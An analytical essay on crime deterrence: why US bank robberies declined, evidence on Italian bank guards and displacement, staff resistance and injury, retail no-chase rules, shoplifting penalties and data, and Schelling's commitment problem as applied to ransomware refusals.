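Robbers have expected tellers to comply since at least the late 1960s, and during that time bank robbery in the United States has risen sharply and then collapsed. The FBI counted 9,540 bank robberies in 1992 and 1,362 in 2023, according to Crime and Justice News' *Bank Robberies See Dramatic Decline Over Past Few Decades*. The 2023 total appears to be the latest the FBI has published for banks. Axios' *FBI* (2026) reports that robbery of all kinds fell another 18.5 per cent in 2025, so a large rebound at banks seems unlikely.

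The table compares the number of robberies with the number of branches. The 2001 count comes from *Summary and Interpretation of Bank Crime Statistics, 2001* (Erickson and Balzer, 2003), and the 1970 and 2021 counts come from *Bandits are losing interest in robbing banks* (The Conversation). The rates are approximate because the FBI has counted bank crime in more than one way.

| Year | Bank robberies | Branches | Robberies per 100 branches |
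|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 2,000 | 22,000 | 9 |
| 2001 | 8,496 | 70,000 | 12 |
| 2021 | 1,724 | 72,000 | 2.4 |

Extra branches can account for most of the increase in robberies between 1970 and 2001. They probably can't explain why robberies quadrupled between 1965 and 1975, since branches took 30 years to triple. The later fall must have another cause, because there were about as many branches in 2021 as in 2001.

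Bank robbery has become much less lucrative. According to The Conversation, the typical haul in the late 1960s was about $5,200, worth over $38,000 in 2019 dollars, while the average in 2019 was only $4,200. But by Weisel's figures, the haul had already fallen to around $4,000 in the early 2000s, when there were still more than 8,000 robberies a year. Smaller hauls may have mattered more once thieves had better alternatives. In 2016, convicted credit card offenders had taken over $60,000 on average and received sentences of just over two years. A shift from robbery to fraud would fit Becker's prediction that people choose between crimes partly by what each one pays.

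A Canadian bank's experience also suggests that rewards matter. It installed machines that limit how much cash a teller can withdraw, and robberies fell by 65 per cent in two years. This is another before-and-after comparison without a control group, though.

Better detection is harder to credit for the national decline. Police solved 80 per cent of bank robberies in 1976 and 58 per cent in 2001, and Pinkerton reports that they identified an average of 52 per cent of robbers between 2019 and 2023. These measures differ slightly, but they show no sign of improvement. The security chief of Fifth Third, a bank that uses about 60,000 cameras, told American Banker that its arrest rate had risen from around 30 to 70 per cent in five years and its robbery rate had fallen by about 70 per cent in a decade. But robberies nationwide fell almost as much, from 3,870 in 2012 (ABA Journal, *Old-fashioned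 bank robberies are declining*) to 1,362 in 2023.

Colorado, which had more bank robberies than any other state in 2021, provides better evidence for the effect of later consequences. Federal prosecutors filed 20 bank robbery charges there in 2020, 75 in 2021 and 86 in 2022. CPR News' *Colorado bank robberies down after charges went up* (2025) reports that robberies in the Denver area fell from 151 in 2021 to 34 in 2024. The acting US attorney said investigators had learned of robbers and would-be robbers discussing the likelihood of federal prosecution and losing interest as it rose.

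Denver's fall of 77 per cent is much larger than the national fall of 21 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Deterrence may not explain all of the drop in Denver. One robber had hit 12 banks in about three months, so imprisoning a few such people would have prevented many robberies. Customers had also stopped wearing pandemic masks, which had let robbers reach the counter without suspicion. But nothing suggests that Denver's tellers had become less compliant, so the number of attacks can probably fall a long way even if the immediate response to them stays the same.

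Bank robbery also rises and falls with crime in general. Over the 20 years to 2023, all robberies reported to the FBI fell by about 50 per cent, while bank robberies fell by 83 per cent. If bank robberies had also fallen by 50 per cent, there would have been about three times as many in 2023.

A constant policy can't explain either the rise or the fall, but it could have raised the number of robberies throughout. If compliance added 30 per cent to the total every year, for example, the total would rise and fall in the same proportions as it would without it. The national figures therefore can't be used to measure how many robberies compliance causes. They do show that a country where nearly all banks comply can have as few as about two robberies a year for every 100 branches.

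The number of robberies limits what banks could now gain by changing the policy. Even if compliance caused half of the robberies in 2023, ending it would have prevented only about 680 nationwide, and tellers would have been resisting the robbers in the other 680 or so.

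## What guards and resisting staff change

Nearly all American banks have their staff comply with robbers, but some Italian bank branches post a guard at the door. The guards wear uniforms and stand outside during opening hours, so robbers can see which branches have one. A guard differs from a teller who refuses to hand over money, but both give a robber reason to expect resistance on the spot. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2021), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, estimated that a guard lowers the likelihood of a robbery at the branch by 35 to 40 per cent. Over half of the robberies deterred at guarded branches move to nearby branches without guards.

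### Comparing branches with and without guards

The data come from the Italian Banking Association's yearly census of branches from 2000 to 2009, which lists each branch's location, security measures and every robbery attempt it reported. According to a 2019 version of the paper, the data cover 71 per cent of Italian bank robberies in those years. Branches averaged 0.07 robbery attempts a year, and 8 per cent had a guard.

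Across Italy, branches with guards had almost as many robberies as branches without, because banks hire guards where robbers are active. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni therefore divided the country into squares and compared branches within the same square, allowing for national changes from year to year. As the squares shrank from 800 to 25 kilometres across, the estimated effect of a guard grew from 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points. It barely changed as the squares shrank further, to 500 metres. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni take this stability as a sign that the comparison had removed most of the local differences in crime.

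Branches also hired and dismissed guards during the decade, so the researchers could compare the same branch with and without a guard. That comparison found a reduction of only 1.6 points. They attribute the small estimate to the census, which recorded only whether a branch had a guard at the end of the year. If a bank was robbed in March and hired a guard in June, the robbery was counted as one at a guarded branch. When they excluded the years in which a branch hired or dismissed a guard, the estimate rose to 3.7 points.

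That correction is reasonable, but regression to the mean could still exaggerate the effect if banks hire guards after unusually bad years. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni partly address this by controlling for each branch's robberies in the previous year, which hardly changed the result.

Because the census counts attempts, the reduction consists of robberies that nobody tried at that branch, rather than robberies that a guard stopped.

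### One branch and its neighbour

The paper measures displacement by how the risk to an unguarded branch varied with the share of other branches in its 500-metre square that had guards. The risk was 1.7 points higher if all of them had guards than if none did. Guarded branches showed no reliable increase.

Suppose that two branches on the same street, A and B, each have an 8 per cent risk of being robbed in a year, and that a guard reduces a branch's own risk by 3.2 percentage points, the estimate for squares of this size.

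| | Robberies per 100 years at A | Robberies per 100 years at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a guard | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Only A has a guard | 4.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Both have guards | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

When branch A hires a guard, it has 3.2 fewer robberies per century, but branch B has 1.7 more, so the street has only 1.5 fewer. Anyone who compared the two branches afterwards would find a gap of 4.9 and could easily mistake it for the number of robberies prevented.

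If a guard costs about €40,000 a year, bank A spends €1.25 million for each robbery it avoids, and each robbery prevented on the street as a whole costs €2.7 million. The average haul in Italy was about €16,000, so guards cost far more than the cash they save. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni suggest that banks, staff and customers may put a high value on feeling safer.

If B then hires a guard too, it avoids 4.9 robberies and pushes none back to A. A guard is therefore worth more to a branch whose neighbours already have guards, so similar branches may all end up with guards or all without. Either outcome can be stable, even if the other would be better for everyone. This is why the authors doubt that a tax on guards would help much and prefer rules that move a whole local market to one outcome or the other.

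In dense city markets they favour requiring guards, because there are many robberies to prevent and robbers have no unguarded branch nearby to turn to if every branch has a guard. In sparse rural markets they favour restricting guards, because guards there prevent few robberies and a relatively large share of those move to neighbouring branches, which probably have no guard. In their simulation, a ban on guards would add no more than five robberies a year in most 25-kilometre squares, but more than 50 in each of Rome, Naples, Milan and Palermo.

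The simulation of the opposite policy, requiring guards everywhere, is harder to believe. It predicts that robberies would fall by more than 75 per cent in almost the whole country. But it subtracts roughly the same 4 percentage points from every branch's risk, and the average risk in the safer half of Italy's provinces was only 4 per cent.

The argument about rural branches also needs qualifying, because a guard can't push robbers to a neighbouring branch at the about 41 per cent of all branches that had no other branch in their 500-metre square. The main argument against guarding these branches is that guards cost a lot and prevent little.

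Robbers deterred by a guard may also travel further than the study could detect. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni found no displacement in squares more than a kilometre across, but a few extra robberies scattered over a province would be hard to see. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Bank Robbery*, a guide for American police, describes bank robbers as travelling further than other criminals. In Milan, a robber who had just robbed a bank chose another bank next 90 per cent of the time. A guard's net benefit could therefore be smaller than 1.5 robberies prevented per century.

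### Why most reviews find less displacement

Most research on crime prevention finds less displacement than this. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places, such as extra patrols and better lighting, and concluded that they do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) found that concentrated policing was more likely to reduce crime in the surrounding streets than to increase it. Criminologists call such a reduction a diffusion of benefits. It can happen if offenders overestimate how far the extra policing extends.

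In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures and found that displacement was the exception and, where it occurred, was on average smaller than the reduction in crime. The Italian result is partly consistent with this, since displacement was smaller than the fall in robberies at guarded branches but cancelled more than half of it.

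The evidence for diffusion may be less reassuring than it seems, because researchers may have looked for it mainly where they expected to find it. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure it, and signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 that tried to measure that. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely, but fewer than half as many studies looked for it.

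Maheshri and Mastrobuoni object that an evaluator of patrols has to guess which streets offenders will regard as alternatives. If offenders think the patrols cover those streets as well, crime falls there, and the evaluator misses any displacement further away. Displacement is easier to measure among banks because researchers know where every alternative target is.

The type of crime also matters. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, found that when the authorities increased their presence on some streets in Bogotá, crime in most cases appeared to move to neighbouring streets. Property crime seemed to move most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. They suggest that people with a lasting motive go elsewhere, whereas a crime of passion, once prevented, may never happen. Bank robbers have a lasting motive, since they still want money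 after seeing a guard.

Displacement also depends on whether offenders can tell protected targets from unprotected ones. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite research on car tracking devices, which found that theft fell for all cars where thieves couldn't see the devices. Where the devices were visible, as in Mexico, thieves appeared to turn to cars without them. Similarly, a bank that announced its tellers would resist might send robbers to other banks. If robbers knew only that some tellers resist, every bank might benefit a little.

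### Screens that block a raid

Some British banks have screens that shoot up between the teller and the robber. *Robbing banks* (Reilly, Rickman and Witt, 2012) found that these screens reduced the probability of a successful raid by one third. A 70 per cent chance of success would fall to 47 per cent if that means a third of the original probability, or to 37 per cent if it means 33 percentage points. Only 12 per cent of British banks had the screens, perhaps because the money lost in raids was low compared with the cost of installing more.

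This finding shows that screens blocked some raids, but not whether they deterred any. Scientific American's *The Return on the Average Bank Robbery Is "Rubbish"* reports that the data covered 364 raids between 2005 and 2008, so they leave out anyone who saw a screen and decided not to attempt a robbery. In the earlier formula, the screens reduced s, but their effect on A, the number of attempts, is unknown. A might have risen if robbers who failed tried again elsewhere.

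Mastrobuoni objected that "dumb robbers" target branches with fast screens, while professionals inspect the place first. If so, some of the failed robberies attributed to screens are due to the robbers' incompetence. Screens would also deter professionals, or at least send them to another branch, and the British figures would not reflect that effect at all.

Evidence on fixed barriers is mixed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that one bank's risk of robbery fell by 25 per cent after it installed them. But barriers did not prevent robbery in the Washington area in the late 1970s, when 44 per cent of banks had them. In Britain, Germany and Switzerland, robberies were less successful at banks with barriers. Barriers also leave customers on the robber's side of the glass. Robbers took hostages at 17 per cent of German banks with barriers, a figure that presumably covers only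 banks that were robbed.

### Injuries when staff resist

The safety argument for compliance depends on the premise that resistance gets people hurt. Yau, Casteel and colleagues (2015) tested this for customers in *Does Employee Resistance During a Robbery Increase the Risk of Customer Injury?* They used a large city police department's reports of 697 retail and service robberies between 2008 and 2012 that documented both an employee and a customer on the scene. They counted a customer as injured if the robber made physical contact with the customer, which happened in 75 robberies. They counted employees as resisting if they were uncooperative, argumentative or physically aggressive.

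Customers were injured in 8 of the 32 robberies in which staff resisted (25 per cent) and in 67 of the other 665 (10 per cent). After adjusting for weapons and the numbers of robbers and customers, Yau and colleagues estimated that customers were 2.6 times as likely to be injured when staff resisted. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

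Of the 32 resisted robberies, only 2 were at service businesses, the category that includes banks, and in 23 the robber used no weapon. The result mostly reflects shop staff confronting unarmed people, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a teller refuses an armed robber.

*Employee Resistance and Injury During Commercial Robberies* (Jones, Casteel and Peek-Asa, 2015), a companion study, used 3,775 robberies from the same set of reports, with or without customers present. It separated active resistance, such as arguing or refusing to hand over money, from passive resistance, such as setting off an alarm, running away or being unable to open the safe.

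| Staff response | Robberies | Share in which an employee suffered an injury | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061 | 22% | 1 |
| Passive | 643 | 19% | 0.93 |
| Active | 1,071 | 52% | 1.49 |

The adjustment accounts for the type of business, the time of day, weapons, what the robber took and whether customers were present. It reduces the ratio for active resistance from 2.35 to 1.49, so much of the raw difference came from the kinds of robbery in which staff resist. Passive resistance made no detectable difference, which suggests a bank could let staff stall or raise the alarm without putting them in much more danger.

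Staff were 2.67 times as likely to resist actively when the robber took only goods. They were 27 per cent less likely to resist actively when the robber had a weapon, and 15 per cent more likely during the day than at night. Bank staff were 70 per cent less likely to resist actively than staff at petrol stations and convenience stores, and were injured in only 6 per cent of robberies.

Many of the resisted robberies may have begun as shoplifting. Police record a theft as a robbery only if the thief uses or threatens force, so a theft becomes a robbery when a clerk stops a thief at the door and the thief shoves past. If the thief drops the goods and leaves quietly, the incident never enters these data. That omission makes confronting a thief look more dangerous than it is. The data also leave out thefts that staff ignored, which makes ignoring a thief look more dangerous than it is too.

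The two studies also disagree about how common resistance was. Jones and colleagues found active resistance in 28 per cent of robberies, while Yau and colleagues found resistance of any kind in only 5 per cent. The researchers must have applied different standards to the police narratives, and some of the 665 robberies without recorded resistance probably did involve it. The presence of customers can't explain the difference, since Jones and colleagues found that it had no effect on active resistance.

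### Which came first

An employee may resist because the robber has already turned violent. Suppose a robber hits a cashier, the cashier hits back, and the police record both the injury and the resistance. The resistance did not cause the injury, but the case still raises the injury rate for resisted robberies. Jones and colleagues say their results cannot show whether resistance causes injury because they did not know the order of events.

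Philip Cook had raised this problem three decades earlier in *Relationship Between Victim Resistance and Injury in Noncommercial Robbery* (1986). He examined 1,470 robberies of individuals from a national survey of crime victims, each involving a weapon and at least one adult male robber. Victims who did not resist were about twice as likely to escape attack. Forceful resistance may provoke violence, or victims may usually fight back only after they are attacked. Cook concluded that the data could not show whether the victims who fought back had judged badly.

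Knowing the order of events would help but would not settle the matter. Cook points out that a victim may resist because the robber is plainly determined to hurt somebody whatever the victim does. On the other hand, if staff resist mainly when a robber looks nervous or weak, the records will make resistance seem safer than it would be if a rule told everyone to resist.

Kleck and DeLone (1993), in *Victim Resistance and Offender Weapon Effects in Robbery*, analysed more than 4,500 robberies from later years of the same national survey. Any kind of resistance appeared to make a robbery less likely to succeed. Unarmed physical force against the robber appeared to increase the victim's risk of injury, while resisting with a gun appeared to reduce it. Few banks would want armed tellers. The finding about unarmed force supports telling staff not to grapple with robbers, but it gives less support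 to a rule that they must hand over everything at once.

### When compliance does less harm

Compliance may make each robbery less harmful but robberies more frequent. If q is the average harm per attempt (s × h + c in the earlier formula), compliance does less harm in total than resistance if

A(comply) / A(resist) < q(resist) / q(comply)

For example, if resisted robberies are twice as harmful, compliance is the better policy unless it more than doubles the number of robberies.

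If resisting staff deterred as many robbers as a guard does, resistance at both branches in the example would cut robberies from 16 to 9.6 per century. Compliance would therefore mean 1.67 times as many robberies. That is less than the risk ratio of 2.6 for customers, so compliance would still protect them, but more than the ratio of 1.49 for staff, so slightly fewer employees would get hurt if both branches resisted.

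If only branch A resisted, its staff injuries would fall by about 11 per cent, but injuries at the two branches combined would rise by about 5 per cent because some robbers would go to branch B instead.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. If staff often resist because a robber is already violent, the true ratios are lower than 2.6 and 1.49, which weakens the case for compliance. The case is stronger if an arguing teller deters fewer robbers than a uniformed guard, which seems likely, or if resistance drives away timid robbers first and leaves a more dangerous group. The customer study also left out killings, which matter far more than the shoves that make up many of the recorded injuries. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 deaths per 1,000 robberies of commercial premises, so even a small effect of resistance on deaths could outweigh everything else in the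 calculation.

Banks can also make robbery less attractive without asking anyone to resist. Italian bank robberies began to decline in 2008, and the head of security at the Italian Banking Association attributes this to time-locked vaults, which severely limit how much cash tellers can get at quickly. American bank robberies declined similarly without any known change in tellers' behaviour, so the locks may not explain the whole decline in Italy.

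## Shops that tell staff not to stop thieves

Many large retailers forbid staff to stop shoplifters, for much the same reason that banks forbid tellers to resist robbers. Under these *no-chase rules*, employees may usually watch a suspected thief, offer help and call the police, but they may not grab anyone or follow the thief outside. The National Retail Federation's *The Impact of Retail Theft & Violence Report* (2025) covers 70 companies that make about a quarter of American retail sales. About 43 per cent of them bar all employees from approaching or stopping a suspect, and most of the others allow only security staff or managers to do so.

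Retailers enforce these rules. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Lululemon, a clothing chain, fired two employees who had followed a gang of masked thieves out of a shop and called the police. The company said it fired them for following the thieves, not for making the call. Lowe's, a hardware chain, fired a 68-year-old employee who tried to stop three people from leaving with $2,000 of goods. One of the three had punched the employee in the face. Lowe's reversed the firing after a public backlash.

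Shops have these rules partly to prevent injuries, and the evidence that staff get hurt more often when they resist partly supports that reason. Shops also want to limit their costs. A lawyer who handles workplace lawsuits told The Washington Times that companies would "rather take a loss on $500 in goods" than pay medical bills, face a lawsuit or replace an employee. Stopping the wrong person can also lead to a lawsuit.

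Unlike banks, shops can seldom count on the police to catch the thief afterwards. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of Shoplifting*, only about one in 150 shoplifting incidents leads to the thief's capture and police action. At that rate, someone who stole every day would go about five months between arrests.

A no-chase rule can hardly change how often thieves succeed, because most already do. The Washington Times cites an estimate that shops catch about 2 per cent of thefts, so catching none would raise the success rate only from 98 to 100 per cent. But those catches may account for most of a thief's risk of arrest, in which case the rule would remove most of the expected penalty. A thief who knows about the rule also has less need to hide anything and can fill a trolley instead of a pocket, so each theft could do more harm even if the number of thefts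 stayed the same.

### Not stopping, not reporting and not punishing

Shops decide whether staff intervene in thefts and whether to report them, while legislators and prosecutors decide what happens to thieves who are caught. People who argue publicly about shoplifting often blame general leniency without separating these decisions.

| Policy | What changes for the thief | Evidence needed to measure the effect |
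|---|---|---|
| Staff do not intervene | Less risk of capture in the shop | Stock losses at similar shops with and without the rule, where reporting stays the same |
| Shops do not report thefts | Less risk that the police investigate | Stock losses before and after a shop stops reporting, since police figures would fall automatically |
| Legislators or prosecutors lower the penalty | A lighter punishment, or none, after capture | Theft before and after the change, compared with places or crimes that it does not affect |

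One of these policies can lead to another, because a lighter penalty for theft can discourage shops from reporting it. In the National Retail Federation's survey, 64 per cent of companies reported fewer than half of their thefts to the police. Their most common reasons were that the police did not respond and that the loss was too small or below the value at which theft becomes a felony, the more serious class of crime in American law.

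In California, whether a shoplifter was punished could depend on what the shop's staff did. *Retail Theft in California* (2025), a report by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, explains that police could generally arrest someone for a misdemeanour, the less serious class of crime, only if they saw it happen or if a witness made a citizen's arrest and handed the person over. If a shop told its staff not to take part in arrests, the police might have no power to make one. A law passed in 2024 lets officers arrest a shoplifter they did not see steal if they have good reason to believe the person did it.

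### Arresting shoplifters or letting them go

The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, funded an experiment on whether arrest deters shoplifters. *Should you arrest that person?* (Williams, Forst and Hamilton, 1987) describes how security staff at nine department stores alternated between handing the shoplifters they caught to the police and releasing them. The experiment covered 1,593 cases between August 1983 and April 1984 and excluded some people, including those with two or more earlier arrests in the chain's stores and those who had injured somebody.

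Over the next six months, 10 per cent of the arrested shoplifters and 9 per cent of the released ones were caught shoplifting again. Arrest therefore had no detectable effect overall, but the results differed by age.

| Group | Caught shoplifting again | Arrested for another crime | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 17, arrested (253) | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| Under 17, released (315) | 5% | 10% | 13% |
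| 17 and over, arrested (426) | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| 17 and over, released (352) | 12% | 8% | 17% |

Williams and colleagues emphasise that arrested juveniles committed fewer other crimes, and suggest that the local juvenile courts took shoplifting more seriously than the adult courts did. They do not discuss the opposite result for adults: 26 per cent of those arrested got into trouble again, compared with 17 per cent of those released.

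Arrest may have made adults more likely to reoffend, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. Alternating should have split each age group about evenly, yet the arrested group contains 55 per cent of the adults and 45 per cent of the juveniles. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Guards may not always have followed the sequence. If they tended to hand over the adults who seemed most likely to steal again, that could explain the adult result even if arrest did no harm. Similar choices could have distorted the juvenile result.

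Guards made the shoplifters they released wait a long time, warned them sternly and asked them to sign a statement, often an admission. Arrested adults were seldom prosecuted in that area. The experiment compared two unpleasant experiences for people staff had already stopped, so it can't show what happens when staff stop nobody.

### People whom prosecutors let off

Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2021), in *Misdemeanor Prosecution*, studied a more lenient outcome, not being prosecuted. They used records of non-violent misdemeanours from 2004 to 2018 in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. The prosecutor on duty in the courtroom decided whether to prosecute each case, and some were more lenient than others. Defendants could not choose their prosecutor, so whether they got a lenient one was close to random.

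The estimates apply to defendants whom a lenient prosecutor would let off but a strict one would not, about 10 per cent of the sample. Not being prosecuted reduced their chance of a new criminal complaint within two years from roughly 55 to 26 per cent. The effect was largest for people without a criminal record. Agan and colleagues think this is because prosecution gives them one, which can make it harder to find work and leaves them less to lose. For people who already had a record, presumably including many habitual shop thieves, the results were too imprecise to rule out an increase in crime.

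This study can't measure how leniency affects people who have not been caught. People deciding whether to steal in Boston did not know which prosecutor would be on duty, so letting one defendant off gave nobody else a reason to start stealing. An announced policy of not prosecuting could give them one. The study estimates that letting off 100 of these defendants prevents about 170 new complaints against them over two years. If the announcement led to more than 170 additional complaints against other people for every 100 defendants let off, total complaints would rise.

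A new district attorney in Suffolk County later provided a partial test by adopting a general policy of not prosecuting many of these offences. Agan and colleagues found no apparent increase in reported crime. This is some evidence against a large effect on the public, but it is weaker for shoplifting than for crimes that victims report consistently, because shops may stop reporting thefts they expect nobody to prosecute.

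### Lower penalties for theft

Between 2005 and 2019, forty American states raised the value at which theft becomes a felony. *Better stealing than dealing* (Billings, Makowsky and colleagues, 2025) compared crime before and after each change and found that theft increased, and that the increase grew over time. A co-author's summary, Economist Writing Every Day's *Better Stealing than Dealing* (2025), reports that theft arrests rose within six months and stayed higher for three years. Burglary and robbery, which are felonies whatever the value of the goods, did not change. Arrests for drug dealing fell, which suggests that some dealers switched to stealing, as Becker's theory would predict.

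Arrests are often a poor measure of crime because they also depend on how hard the police work. That problem seems less serious here because police usually have less reason to make an arrest for a misdemeanour than for a felony, and the researchers found no change in enforcement. The effect grew, perhaps because news of the lower penalty spread slowly or because shorter sentences left more thieves free to steal.

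An older study by Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) compared 30 states that raised their thresholds between 2000 and 2012 with 20 that did not. Property crime and larceny (theft without force) fell slightly more in the states that did not raise their thresholds, but the difference was not statistically significant. This does not contradict the newer study, because a higher threshold lowers the penalty only for thefts between the old value and the new one, and an increase in those could easily be too small to detect in a state's total for all theft.

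Prosecutors can raise the threshold without a change in the law. In December 2016 Kim Foxx, the chief prosecutor of Cook County, which includes Chicago, stopped charging most shoplifters with felonies for thefts below $1,000 (Demarest 2016, *Shoplifting Under $1,000 Will No Longer Be A Felony, Kim Foxx Says*). Felony charges for retail theft fell by more than half in less than a month. *Incarceration and Reform Cook County Illinois* compares the periods just before and after the change and finds a slight month-to-month increase in retail theft, but argues that the benefits of detaining fewer people outweighed it. Foxx's successor has since restored felony charges for thefts above $300, according to the Cook County State's Attorney's Office's *Organized Crime and Retail Theft*.

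California's Proposition 47 is the best-known example, but the evidence on shops is poor. The measure, which voters passed in November 2014, made most thefts of up to $950 misdemeanours. In *Crime after Proposition 47 and the Pandemic*, a study for the Public Policy Institute of California, Lofstrom, Martin and Barton (2024) examined whether crime rose more in counties where police began solving fewer thefts. Statewide, the share of larcenies that police solved fell from 16 per cent in 2014 to 11 per cent in 2017. The researchers estimate that this decline increased larceny by 1.1 per cent and burglary by nearly 3 per cent, but reduced reported shoplifting by 2.2 per cent.

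Catching fewer thieves is unlikely to have reduced theft from shops. Lofstrom and colleagues suggest that shops stopped reporting thefts when they expected no result, or that police recorded some thefts as commercial burglaries instead. The second explanation fits a rise in the share of commercial burglaries that happened in the daytime, when shops are open, from about 54 per cent to 64 per cent by 2017. The full PPIC report concludes that the available data cannot reliably show what Proposition 47 did to retail theft.

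England and Wales have a similar argument about thefts below £200. In 2014 Parliament made shop theft up to that value an offence that magistrates normally try, with a maximum sentence of six months, although adult defendants could still choose a jury trial. Such thefts remained crimes, but retailers complained that police treated them as unimportant. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed to repeal this rule. The rule's effect is hard to measure because it applied throughout England and Wales at once, leaving no area under the old law for comparison.

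### Why the theft figures disagree

Reported shoplifting in the United States rose by about 15 per cent per person between 2017 and 2025. O'Malley (2026), in *The state of retail crime*, finds that police forces reported 2.3 times as many offences to the FBI in 2025 as in 2017, but the forces that sent in figures also covered about twice as many people.

Local shoplifting figures can depend on how a few shops report thefts. *Deciphering Retail Theft Data* (Hall, 2024) describes a Target store in San Francisco that began using a new system to report thefts in September 2021. The store's location accounted for 6.3 per cent of the city's shoplifting reports in August and 39.8 per cent in September. The change in reporting is a much more likely explanation than a sudden move by thieves to that store.

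In New York, reported shoplifting rose by 68.1 per cent between 2019 and 2022, then fell by 7.3 per cent in 2023. Hall points out that about 3,500 of the 4,700 fewer reports in 2023 were due to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, closing several shops there. Without those closures, the fall would have been about 2 per cent. The earlier rise is easier to believe because robberies that began as shoplifting nearly doubled over the same three years, and shops report those more consistently.

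New York was also unusual. Hall cites a study of 24 cities by the Council on Criminal Justice, a research group, in which reported shoplifting rose by 64 per cent in New York from the first half of 2019 to the first half of 2023 but fell by an average of 7 per cent in the other cities. If national chains apply much the same no-chase rules everywhere, those rules alone can't explain the difference.

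Reported shoplifting in California fell by 9 per cent in 2025 but was still 36 per cent above its 2019 level, according to PPIC's *What California's Next Governor Needs to Know about Criminal Justice*. In 2024 it had been 48 per cent above its pre-pandemic level, according to PPIC's *Overall Crime in California Fell Last Year, but Shoplifting Continued to Rise* (2025). Some of the earlier rise may reflect new online systems that made thefts easier to report, according to *Property Crime Reached Record Lows in 2024* by CJCJ, a Californian group that campaigns for less imprisonment.

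Proposition 36, which raised penalties for repeat shoplifters in California in December 2024, may not explain the fall. *Retail Theft Trends Report* (2026), by the security company Safe and Sound, cites a Council on Criminal Justice estimate that shoplifting fell by 10 per cent in 2025 across 21 American cities. California therefore did no better than those cities, most of which had no such change in the law.

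Retailers' own records can include thefts that nobody reported to the police, but they still miss thefts that nobody noticed. In the National Retail Federation's survey, companies that tracked shoplifting recorded an average increase of 18 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Those 70 companies chose to take part, and firms with a serious theft problem may have been more willing to answer. A shop can also record more thefts because it has installed better cameras.

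### What thieves notice

ECR Group (2016), a retail industry research body, reviewed three to four decades of work on measures that make thieves feel at risk. It found that the chance of being caught mattered most and the punishment least, which fits Felson and Clarke's account of offenders. A no-chase rule could therefore attract more theft than a lighter sentence does.

A security measure deters opportunists only if they notice it and believe it works. Hidden tags do little to deter them, because a thief who sees no tag assumes there is none. Visible tags lose credibility when the door alarm often goes off by mistake and no employee responds. A strict no-chase rule could make this worse, because thieves who learn that nobody will stop them have little reason to fear the alarm. Professional thieves take these devices less seriously than opportunists do and often treat being caught as part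 of the job.

Both kinds of thief regard shop staff as an effective deterrent, but they distinguish between employees. Shoplifters in one interview study, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing quotes, dismissed teenage "skater type" assistants as "kind of lax". They were judging whether staff were paying attention, which they could see for themselves. They probably knew much less about the company's written rules. Staff under a no-chase rule can still greet customers and watch the shelves. Such a shop might therefore attract few additional opportunists, who fear being noticed, but lose more to thieves willing to walk out in full view.

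The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that rules against confronting shoplifters may have made some people feel safer stealing, but it offers no measurement of this effect. No published study appears to have compared theft at similar shops with and without such a rule. The findings on felony thresholds show that thieves respond to some changes in later punishment. It is reasonable to infer that they would also respond to knowing that staff would not stop them, but how much is unknown.

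A large chain could test whether telling staff not to stop thieves increases theft by letting trained security staff stop them in a randomly chosen half of its shops. It could measure losses through regular stock counts instead of police figures, and would need to record injuries. The trial would have to last long enough for thieves to learn which shops had which rule.

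## Announced refusals and whether attackers believe them

Attackers who judge a target by how attentive its staff look may never learn its written rules, so some defenders announce their policies. The United States government declares that it makes no concessions to terrorists who take hostages, and two American states forbid their public bodies to pay hackers who extort them. An announcement can deter people before they try anything, whereas an unannounced refusal deters only those who have failed or heard about other people's failures. But anyone can announce a refusal, so attackers have to judge whether the defender will keep to it.

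### Why a vow may be worth nothing

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a criminal can lock a company's computers and demand $100,000 to unlock them. The attack costs the criminal $10,000. If the company pays, it gets everything back, and if it refuses, it must spend $300,000 rebuilding its systems.

| Criminal's choice | Company's choice | Criminal's gain | Company's loss |
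|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't attack | None needed | $0 | $0 |
| Attacks | Pays | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Attacks | Refuses | −$10,000 | $300,000 |

The company vows never to pay a ransom, hoping that criminals will believe it and leave it alone. Once its computers are locked, the vow has failed to prevent the attack, and keeping it would cost the company $200,000 more than paying, so the company is tempted to pay. A criminal who foresees this ignores the vow and attacks. This is a *commitment problem*, because the company would be better off if it could not change its mind.

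Comparitech's *Ransomware attacks on US government organizations have cost over $1.09 billion* reports that Suffolk County, New York, refused to pay its ransomware attackers even when they reduced their demand to $500,000. The county then spent $17.4 million on recovery, including $12 million on new hardware, some of which it might have needed anyway.

Schelling argued that people can strengthen their position by giving up options. In one of his examples, a kidnapper wants to free a captive but fears the captive will go to the police. The captive can make a promise of silence believable by giving the kidnapper material for blackmail.

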